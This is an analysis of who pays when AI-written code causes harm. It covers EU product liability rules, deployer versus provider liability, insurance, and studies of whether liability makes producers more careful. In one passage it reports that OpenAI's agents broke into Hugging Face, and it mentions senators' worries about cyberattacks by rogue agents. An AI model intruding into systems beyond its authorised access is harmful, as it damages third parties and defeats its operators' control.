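Suppose a large boiler maker builds the heating firm's software into its boilers, and a defect in the software causes €20,000 of damage to someone's home. Both firms are liable, and Article 12 allows courts to hold them liable jointly and severally, so the homeowner can collect the full €20,000 from either firm, but not from both. She will probably choose the boiler maker, which is easier to find and more likely to have the money. Under Article 14, the boiler maker can then seek repayment (recourse) from the heating firm. National law determines how much the boiler maker can recover.

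The boiler maker cannot seek repayment from the software maker if it waived that right by contract and the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The EU defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Linked and partner companies count towards these limits, so a large company cannot use the waiver by moving its programmers into a small subsidiary.

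The homeowner can still sue either firm despite the waiver. But if she sues the boiler maker, the heating firm pays nothing, so the heating firm's share of harm borne, s, is zero for that claim. The boiler maker now has a reason to check code it did not write. It could refuse to sign the waiver until it has seen test results, or do its own test of the software with a dead sensor. If it signs without checking, the waiver removes the heating firm's incentive to be careful and puts nothing in its place.

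Large AI providers do not qualify for this waiver, but the liability caps in their contracts may have a similar effect. The directive stops a firm from capping what it owes the injured person, but not what it owes other firms. If the neighbour won €20,000 from an AI provider, the provider would have to pay all of it. If she won it from the heating firm instead, the firm might recover no more than a year's fees from the provider, even if a court found the provider liable too.

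If the maker is outside the EU, an importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU is also liable. A claimant who can't identify any liable firm in the EU can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule covers online marketplaces that give consumers the impression that the marketplace is the seller or controls the seller. Some app stores might therefore be liable for a defective app whose maker they cannot trace.

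### The case for charging whoever deploys the agent

*AI and Liability*, a 2026 essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, argues that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is responsible for what its human writers publish and for the contracts its representatives sign. If using AI removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with less reliable software.

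The essay begins with a June 2026 ruling in which a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Google had argued that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier also describes a Canadian case that Air Canada lost after it refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

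Both cases support holding a firm liable for its AI, but neither settles whether the firm that deploys an agent or the company that built it should be responsible. Google had both built and deployed its AI, and the passenger sued only the airline. The Munich case was about false statements, and Schneier acknowledges that the ruling may not stand, but the defence the court rejected resembles the AI providers' instructions to check all output. A provider can use those instructions against a customer that agreed to them, but they are a much weaker defence against the neighbour, who did not agree to them.

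Under strict liability, the heating firm is already responsible for its product whoever wrote the code, so treating the agent as its representative would change little. Doing so could have a large effect on negligence claims. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's careless mistake at work even if it supervised the employee well. If courts applied this rule to coding agents, they would ask whether a careful programmer would have made the same change. The neighbour could then win even if the heating firm had tested thoroughly and used a good AI reviewer.

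Such a rule would treat human and AI authors alike. Like strict liability, it would let the firm choose how to review code. But it is hard to decide what counts as carelessness in software that does not get tired or distracted. A court might compare the AI agent with other agents rather than with programmers, and the standard of care would then rise with each new model.

### The case for charging the AI provider

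A provider can prevent the same mistake for all its customers at once. Suppose 100,000 firms use one coding agent and each ships 1,000 changes a year. The provider could spend $10 million on training that lowers the rate of serious defects from 0.5% to 0.49%. Across 100 million changes, that would prevent 10,000 defects a year. If each defect would have cost outsiders $20,000, the training would save them $200 million a year. The heating firm's share of that benefit would be only $2,000 a year, so it would never pay for the training alone.

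In theory, the provider does not need to be liable. If software firms had to pay for all the harm, each would pay up to $2 more per change for the better agent, and the provider would earn back its $10 million many times over. At an s of 10%, each firm would pay at most 20 cents more. That would still bring in $20 million a year, so even weak liability could be enough if customers knew which agent was better.

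Customers probably would not notice an improvement from a 0.5% defect rate to 0.49%. Telling the two rates apart reliably would require counting the serious defects in nearly 8 million changes from each agent, and the heating firm would need almost 8,000 years to ship that many. The provider is much better placed to detect the difference, because it sees how its agent performs for all its customers. This is the best reason to make the provider bear some of the loss directly, and it applies mainly to small improvements that customers can't see.

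However, providers often do not know what their customers' code is for. If they had to pay for all damage the code caused, they would raise prices for every customer, and makers of music players would in effect subsidise makers of heating apps. Providers might also forbid their agents from working on heating systems, even where an agent would write safer code than a person.

Making the provider pay for everything would also leave the heating firm with little reason to test the app, even for something as simple as a dead sensor. Splitting the bill equally would not solve this, because each party would pay for only half of the harm it could have prevented. A better rule would give the firm a claim against its provider only if the firm had taken reasonable care. The firm would then have a reason to test, and the provider would pay for defects that reasonable tests do not catch. Courts would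 have to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is already difficult in negligence cases.

### Proposals to make AI companies pay

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims under national fault law easier, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. It was not meant for cases where an AI only advised a person who then made the decision, so it would have applied more naturally to an agent-written change that nobody read than to one an engineer had approved.

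The European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law for AI companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

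Van Sparrentak's comparison is less helpful for AI-written code than for AI products, because the maker of a defective heating app is already liable in much the same way as the maker of a charger. A new law would add most if it covered the company that provides the coding agent, or losses that the product liability directive leaves out, such as a business's lost sales. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act provides for fines but not compensation.

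Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in September 2026, American senators from both parties wanted makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when those systems are misused. The senators hoped this would encourage companies to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc reports that Altman raised the idea after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

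| Proposal | Who would be liable | Would it reach an ordinary defect, such as the frozen sensor reading? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Possibly, if a court treated the unread change as the AI system's output |
| New EU liability law | AI companies | Possibly, depending on whether it covered harm from code that a model wrote |
| US senators | Makers and users of advanced models | Probably not, since asking an agent to fix an app is not misuse |
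| Altman | Companies whose models can attack on their own | Probably not, since the idea is a response to attacks |

Autonomous attacks get more attention than ordinary defects, and they are easier to blame on the AI company because its own system did the damage. With an ordinary defect, a software firm chose to ship the code that caused the harm. The American proposals would therefore do little to change whether the heating firm reviews the code its agents write.

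### Which policy pays

If the AI provider pays little, the heating firm may turn to its insurer. Businesses usually need several policies to cover software failures. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, such as the neighbour's injured wrist and damaged ceiling, though insurers sometimes exclude technology work. Professional liability insurance for technology firms mainly covers customers' financial losses, such as the letting company's rent refunds. Cyber insurance covers the cost of responding to an attack and some of the claims that result, but often excludes physical damage. If a stranger switched off the boilers through a flaw in the login system, the cyber policy might pay for the investigation but not for the burst pipes.

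Victims often have insurance as well. The homeowner's insurer may pay for her floor and then pursue the heating firm, as the car dealership's insurer pursued CDK. If the insurer decides that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost, its policyholders cover the loss through their premiums and the heating firm pays nothing. Some losses are uninsured. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will have to bear any resulting losses.

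Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest of these removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for professional and management liability policies.

Such an exclusion may or may not apply to damage from ordinary code that an AI wrote, depending on how its wording is interpreted. The heating firm would argue that a boiler program caused the damage, not generative AI. The insurer would answer that the damage arose from AI because an agent wrote the program. American courts often read "arising from" broadly, which favours the insurer. If the insurer is right, a firm whose agents write nearly all its code has almost no cover.

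Insurers rely on most customers not having a claim in the same year, but one flaw in a popular coding agent could put the same mistake into thousands of policyholders' products at once.

### How premiums affect review

Insurance can weaken the incentive to review code or preserve it, depending on how the insurer sets the price. In the earlier example, AI review leaves a serious defect in 0.5% of changes, and human review lowers this to 0.2%. The heating firm ships 1,000 changes a year, so it expects five serious defects without human review and two with it. Human review costs an extra $38,000 a year and prevents $60,000 of harm. The table assumes that the firm is liable for all of the harm, and it leaves out the insurer's own costs and profit.

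| Insurance | What the firm saves each year through human review | Is human review worth $38,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 in claims | Yes |
| Full cover at a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover at a premium based on the firm's defect rate | $60,000 in premiums | Yes |
| Flat premium, but the firm pays the first $5,000 of each claim | $15,000 in claims | No |

The deductible, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself, would have to be about $12,700 before it alone made human review worthwhile. Raising premiums after a claim creates a similar incentive. With a $5,000 deductible, a claim that also added $8,000 to later premiums would cost the firm $13,000, just enough to justify paying an engineer to review the code.

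Insurers must know how a firm reviews its code before they can reflect that in its premiums. They commonly ask applicants for cyber insurance about login security and backups, and often ask technology firms applying for professional cover about testing and quality control. It is unclear how many ask who or what reads AI-written code. Insurers could check the answer against merge records, which show who approved a change but not how well it was reviewed.

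An insurer could eventually learn more about review than any single firm can. With 1,000 customers like the heating firm, it would see thousands of claims a year and could compare firms that use human review with firms that rely only on AI. If the AI-only firms had no more claims than the others, it could charge them the same premiums, and they would save the cost of the engineers. If they had more claims, it would charge them more. The insurer would need to account for differences in what the firms make, because those that skip human review may also make less dangerous products.

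Insurance premiums cannot create a bigger incentive to review code than the law does, because an insurer saves money only when review prevents claims it would have to pay. At an s of 28%, the estimate for a firm under the EU directive, human review would prevent about $16,800 in claims a year. No insurer would offer a larger discount than that, so the firm would still not spend $38,000 on review.

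### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can lose no more than it has, and Shavell described the consequences in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the heating firm has $300,000 in assets and no insurance, and a defect could freeze all 300 of the letting company's flats, causing $6 million of damage. Even if the firm were liable for all of it and every victim sued, it could pay only 5% of the loss.

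This reduces the firm's incentive to review code. Suppose that having the engineer read a change to the boiler logic costs $38 and lowers the chance of the $6 million failure by 0.003 percentage points. Her review prevents $180 of expected harm, so its benefit to society is well above its cost. But it saves the firm only $9, because the other $171 would fall on victims whom the firm could not pay.

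Coding agents probably make this problem more common. Six people with agents can now build and maintain a product with 100,000 users, which once took a larger company that usually had assets to lose. The possible harm grows with the number of users, but the firm's assets may stay much the same.

Such a firm also has little reason to buy enough insurance. The first $300,000 of cover benefits its owners by protecting the firm's assets, but the remaining $5.7 million would mostly protect victims. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers, and insurers might then charge lower premiums to firms that review code well. But if insurers excluded AI-written code, small firms would be unable to buy the required cover and would be shut out of the market, even if they were careful.

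Under Article 8 of the directive, a member state may use a scheme to compensate victims when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist, preferably without relying on public money. An equal levy on all software makers could fund such a scheme. Like a flat insurance premium, the levy would charge a firm that reviewed every change the same amount as one that reviewed none.

Making AI providers jointly liable would let victims collect from companies with far more money. If a provider had to cover the $5.7 million that the heating firm could not pay, it would have a strong reason to care how its customers used the agent. It could require them to carry insurance, or refuse to let the agent merge boiler code without an independent check. It might also stop serving very small firms, which would protect victims but keep some useful products off the market.

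The letting company can protect itself to some extent by requiring the heating firm to carry a certain amount of insurance before it installs the app in 300 flats. The neighbour can't require this because she has no contract with the firm. Unless the law or a customer requires the insurance, she depends on the six owners choosing to buy it, even though it mostly protects other people.

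## Whether liability has made producers more careful

Liability can encourage code review only if firms respond to it. Economists have examined whether liability changes behavior using models of software makers and studies of manufacturers, doctors and other groups whose liability changed. None of this research measures code review. The models produce conflicting results on whether liability makes software safer, and the evidence from other fields shows clearer effects on which products firms sell than on how carefully they work.

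### Models of software makers

Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, modelled a monopolist that chooses how secure to make its software and what to charge. Security, q, runs from 0 to 1. Customers differ in θ (theta), which scales both what they gain from the software and what they lose when it fails. V is the basic value of perfectly secure software, and a is the basic expected loss from software with no security at all. A customer who bears the risk gets:

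θ × (V − a(1 − q)) − price

If the seller is liable, the customer gets θV − price, and the seller expects to pay a(1 − q) per customer.

Kim found that if the seller serves the whole market either way, liability makes the software less secure and more expensive. Suppose the software has a basic value of $100 and, with no security, a basic loss of $20. Each customer multiplies both by a personal factor between 2 and 3. Security level q removes a fraction q of the loss and costs the seller $40q² per customer. Without liability, the price has to suit the customer with the lowest factor, who will pay $2 more for each dollar off the basic loss, so the seller chooses q = 0.5 and charges $180. With liability, the seller covers the basic loss, so each dollar off it saves the seller only $1. The seller then chooses q = 0.25 and charges $200.

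This result depends on how the model treats compensation. A customer with a θ of 2 suffers $2 for each dollar of basic loss, but in the model, the liable seller can fully compensate that customer with $1. If the seller had to pay customers' real losses, which average 2.5 times the basic loss, it would choose q = 0.625 in the same example, more security than it offers without liability. The result is therefore a better argument against paying victims too little than against making sellers liable.

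The model also assumes that customers know how secure the software is. When Kim let customers underestimate their losses, liability could improve security. If customers in the example believed the basic loss was $5 instead of $20, the seller would choose q = 0.125 without liability and q = 0.25 with it. The homeowner is much closer to this case, because they cannot tell whether anybody read the heating app's code.

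Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay (2011), in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, added patches to the analysis. They found that the effect of liability depends heavily on how losses vary between customers. Patches can improve security and welfare regardless of how losses vary, if they are cheap to install or to write. The heating app meets both conditions because it installs its own updates and has agents to write them, but a patch would not repair pipes that burst before its release.

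*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models software whose users endanger each other, because a computer without the latest patch can help an attack spread. It compares three policies: the maker compensates users for losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists; the maker pays users' costs of installing patches; or the government sets a minimum standard for security investment.

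Requiring the software maker to pay for losses did not raise welfare in the short run, when the software's security was fixed. When the maker could invest in security, liability could increase both investment and welfare, but only if zero-day attacks were rare enough, and then a government standard could work even better. If zero-day attacks were common and patching was not too expensive, the best policy was to have the maker pay part of users' patching costs. A summary of the research, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that a liable maker tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the software and fewer can claim. It suggests that the maker could share patching costs by offering discounts to customers who keep their software updated.

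AI could change the August and Tunca result in either direction. If attackers use AI to find flaws before makers do, zero-day attacks will become more common and liability for losses less useful. If makers search their own code first, zero-day attacks could become rarer and liability for losses more useful. Users of an app that updates itself spend almost nothing on patching, so there is little cost to share. *Security Patch Management* presents another model, in which liability alone cannot produce the best outcome unless customers already install patches on the maker's release schedule. A self-updating app meets that condition, which removes one objection to liability.

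These models fit the heating firm less well in other ways. No attacker was involved in the frozen sensor reading, and a freeze in one flat does not spread to others as an infection spreads between computers. The losses in the models also fall on the software's users, whom the maker can charge more for safer software. The maker cannot charge the neighbour downstairs, so the models probably understate the case for liability where bystanders suffer much of the harm.

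### Manufacturers and their suppliers

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), an early study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, found that liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15% at the average level of liability costs. At very high levels, liability reduced research spending relative to sales. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, which Viscusi and Moore connect to the growing importance of lawsuits over unsafe designs.

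Most American software makers pay very little for the harm they cause, so they are probably in the range where firms with more liability also did more research. But the study compared different firms rather than following firms whose liability changed, so the pattern may exist because firms that do a lot of research sell riskier products. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of care. A heating firm that spent more on new features would count as more innovative even if nobody tested how those features worked when a sensor failed.

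Liability can also drive suppliers away. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold small amounts of plastic to makers of medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed, and many patients sued DuPont instead. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the whole implant market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were the main targets of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, while DuPont and other suppliers patented as many plastics as before.

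In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo conclude that large suppliers may abandon markets where harm is hard to predict and the small firms they supply are likely to go bankrupt, and say this could happen in AI.

The heating firm's AI provider is in much the same position as DuPont, so the implant study supports the fear that a liable provider would forbid its agents to work on boiler software. The consequences would probably be milder than for implants, because the firm could switch to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The firm might then use a worse model and have no provider to share the damages.

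A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of new devices of that kind. For competitors that made the same kind of device, the drop was about half as large. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended. Applications did not fall in firms' other product areas.

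Firms in trouble might have released fewer devices anyway, so Galasso and Luo looked for changes in the number of lawsuits that were unrelated to those troubles. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the strictest federal review. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and Galasso and Luo used this change to confirm that litigation slowed the release of new products.

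The devices that firms introduced during and after the lawsuits also seem to have been safer. They had fewer reports of injury or death, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower sales could explain some of the drop in reports. However, firms also shifted their patents towards safety during the lawsuits, which is harder to explain by lower sales.

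This is the best evidence here that lawsuits make producers more careful, but it concerns firms that were already in court. A software firm may react differently because it can correct a defect in every copy overnight and so has more to lose by delaying. Galasso and Luo note that lawyers advise device makers to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because claimants may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. European software firms have less reason to hold back a fix, because it does not count as an admission under the EU directive.

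### Doctors and patient safety

Medical malpractice gives researchers more to compare, because American states have changed their rules many times. Many states cap compensation for pain and suffering. If the fear of lawsuits makes doctors careful, a cap should lead to more mistakes.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found some evidence that liability makes hospitals more careful. They compared five states that introduced caps on damages between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, before and after the change. Preventable harm to hospital patients became more common in the states with caps. The increase was in certain kinds of non-fatal harm, according to a summary from Zabinski's employer.

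Other studies found no such effect. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records and found no decline in quality after states introduced caps. Mello, Frakes and Blumenkranz (2020), in *Malpractice liability and health care quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found no evidence that liability risk affected avoidable hospital stays or readmissions. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps generally did not harm patients. A Kentucky hospital association, whose members could benefit from lower liability, funded their review.

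A failure to find an effect does not prove there is none. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the Mello review, argues that combining minor legal changes with other measures of liability may have hidden real effects. It adds that doctors often understand the law poorly and do not adjust to differences in their actual risk. Most doctors also have malpractice insurance, so a cap on damages may save their insurers money without changing what a mistake costs them.

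The worked example suggests another explanation. The firm bought the same review at any share of the harm, s, between 2% and 63%. A cap that reduced a hospital's share from 40% to 30% might likewise have no effect if the next useful precaution was expensive. The example also shows why the medical results may not apply to software. AI review costs so little that a small amount of liability can make it worthwhile, while few of a surgeon's precautions cost as little as $2. A firm that already runs AI review to avoid its own losses, however, would do so without liability.

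Doctors also harm patients one at a time, whereas a single error in the heating app can flood hundreds of homes in the same week. Liability should therefore give the firm a stronger incentive to be careful than it gives a doctor, at least until the claims exceed what the firm owns.

Frakes and Jena found that the quality of medical care may have improved when states changed the legal standard of care to require better treatment. The standard doctors had to meet seems to have mattered more than how much they had to pay. This supports the idea that a clear standard for code review could be more effective than larger damages, though the same influence would make an outdated standard more harmful.

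Evidence from driving is just as mixed. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal book and article reviews, there have been nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability deters careless driving, and the effect is debatable.

### Making firms disclose a failure

Nearly all this evidence concerns physical injury, while a software defect often costs people only money. American data breach laws, which require a firm to tell people when it has lost their personal information, show that a duty other than compensation can influence firms in such cases. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states from 2002 to 2009 as they adopted these laws. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

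That effect is modest, and some of it may come from people protecting themselves after a warning, for example by watching their bank accounts, rather than from better security. But the laws impose a cost on the firm even if no customer can prove a loss, which makes them useful where damages claims usually fail. A duty to tell the letting company about the frozen sensor reading would have allowed it to check its empty flats, even though it could not recover the rent refunds.

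### Is product liability worth its cost?

Even if liability makes some firms more careful, it may cost more than the harm it prevents, as A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). Firms already have reason to make safe products, they wrote, because accidents drive customers away and regulators set safety rules, so liability may add little. They supported this with studies of cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine.

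Polinsky and Shavell questioned the other benefits of product liability. Victims often have insurance that pays for some of their losses. Higher prices can warn buyers about a dangerous product, but the cost of lawsuits may push prices too high. They estimated that getting a dollar to a victim through the courts costs, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They concluded that product liability is often not worth having for widely sold products where market forces and regulation are strong.

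Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, shares much of this scepticism. He describes a study by Rubin and Shepherd that linked legal reforms reducing liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, in American states between 1981 and 2000. This is evidence against the view that liability saves lives, but it is weaker evidence about how carefully manufacturers work, since only some accidental deaths involve a defective product.

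John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied to Polinsky and Shavell in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They argued that a few studies of particular products could not support such a broad conclusion, and they objected to judging the law only by its effect on safety and insurance. In their view, product liability gives an injured person the right to hold the firm that wronged her accountable, which matters even if another policy would prevent as many accidents. By this argument, the neighbour should have a claim for her broken wrist even if her lawsuit doesn't lead anyone to read more code.

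Polinsky and Shavell's sceptical argument applies poorly to the heating app. News of a faulty car spreads quickly, but few people will hear about a defect in a six-person firm's app, and the neighbour was never the firm's customer. American regulation of such software is also weak. Their argument is stronger in the EU, where the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to test their products against attacks, though it will not cover most ordinary errors.

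Their point about legal expenses is harder to answer. In the worked example, AI review leaves $100 of expected harm per change. At an s of 10%, victims receive $10, and if legal expenses equal compensation, they add another $10. Raising s to 50% increases both amounts to $50 but does not change which review the firm buys. Society therefore spends an extra $40 per change to deliver an extra $40 to victims, without preventing any more harm. The first few percentage points of liability are well worth their cost if they persuade the firm to buy AI review. Further increases are worthwhile mainly if they change how the firm treats its riskiest code.

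AI could also make claims cheaper to prove. If legal expenses fell to 20 cents for each dollar of compensation, the same increase in s would cost society $8 per change instead of $40. But cheaper lawsuits would probably encourage more people to sue, which could offset some of the saving.

### Withdrawal, paperwork and unread approvals

Some small makers would respond to liability by closing or avoiding risky products. With 1,000 changes a year and AI review, the heating firm would face about $28,000 a year in expected claims at the 28% share estimated for the EU directive. A firm with a profit of $20,000 would have to raise its price to cover that. Its exit would help the neighbour if the letting company replaced the app with something safer. If the letting company went back to old thermostats that fail just as often, the law would have removed a useful product without preventing any burst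 pipes.

The medical device study suggests that such fears can be exaggerated, because the slowdown affected only the disputed products and ended soon after the lawsuits did. But the study covers leading firms, which can survive seven years in court. The implant study shows a more lasting withdrawal, which began when a small manufacturer went bankrupt. A software law that made every supplier liable for the whole loss would risk a similar withdrawal.

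Liability can also affect what firms write down. Viscusi describes a case in which jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch. The company had calculated that a safer latch would cost $100,000 in new tooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and decided the change was not worthwhile. In an experiment, mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against safety even though it had followed a government agency's method.

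A memo that applied the Hand formula honestly could anger a jury, so the heating firm has a reason to record how many checks it ran but not why it left others out. In the EU, the firm could not avoid the subject entirely, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires a written risk assessment. However, an AI agent can write a convincing assessment in minutes, so a long, polished document is poor evidence that anybody thought about dead batteries.

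Safe harbours could make this worse if they reward the wrong procedures. Lawfare points out that a process-based legal framework has to decide which processes are worth their cost. If the rules protect a firm for completing a checklist, the firm will complete it even where an extra test with a sensor disconnected would do more good.

Firms may also keep human review because it is familiar. Viscusi asked a group of judges which of two drugs they would prefer to sell. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but this was uncertain. 57% of the judges chose the old drug, explaining that companies get less blame for well-known risks. A firm might expect judges to react the same way if it replaced an engineer with an AI reviewer that caught more defects but had a shorter record.

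The easiest way to look careful is to have a person approve a change without reading it. Doctors do something similar when they order unnecessary tests so that nobody can accuse them of missing a step. Courtemanche and Garuccio found mixed evidence on whether damage caps reduce testing. They also describe a study of American military hospitals in which active-duty patients, who could not sue their doctors, received fewer diagnostic procedures. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit leads to some extra testing.

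An engineer can approve a change without reading it in about 90 seconds, which costs the firm $1 of her time. Suppose a court accepts that approval as proof of human review, and a firm without such proof pays its share, s, of all the harm. With AI review alone, the firm's cost is $2 + s × $100. Adding the approval removes the liability and brings the cost to $3, so the firm saves money by adding it whenever s exceeds 1%. Proper human review costs $40 and gives the firm no more legal protection. Raising s would therefore only strengthen the firm's incentive to collect approvals, and 0.5% of its changes would still have a serious defect.

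Under strict liability, a firm has to pay for defects whether or not anyone read the code before approving it. Under a negligence rule, a court would have to check whether the engineer who approved the code had actually reviewed it. It might find from the merge record that the engineer approved a 1,000-line change 90 seconds after opening it.
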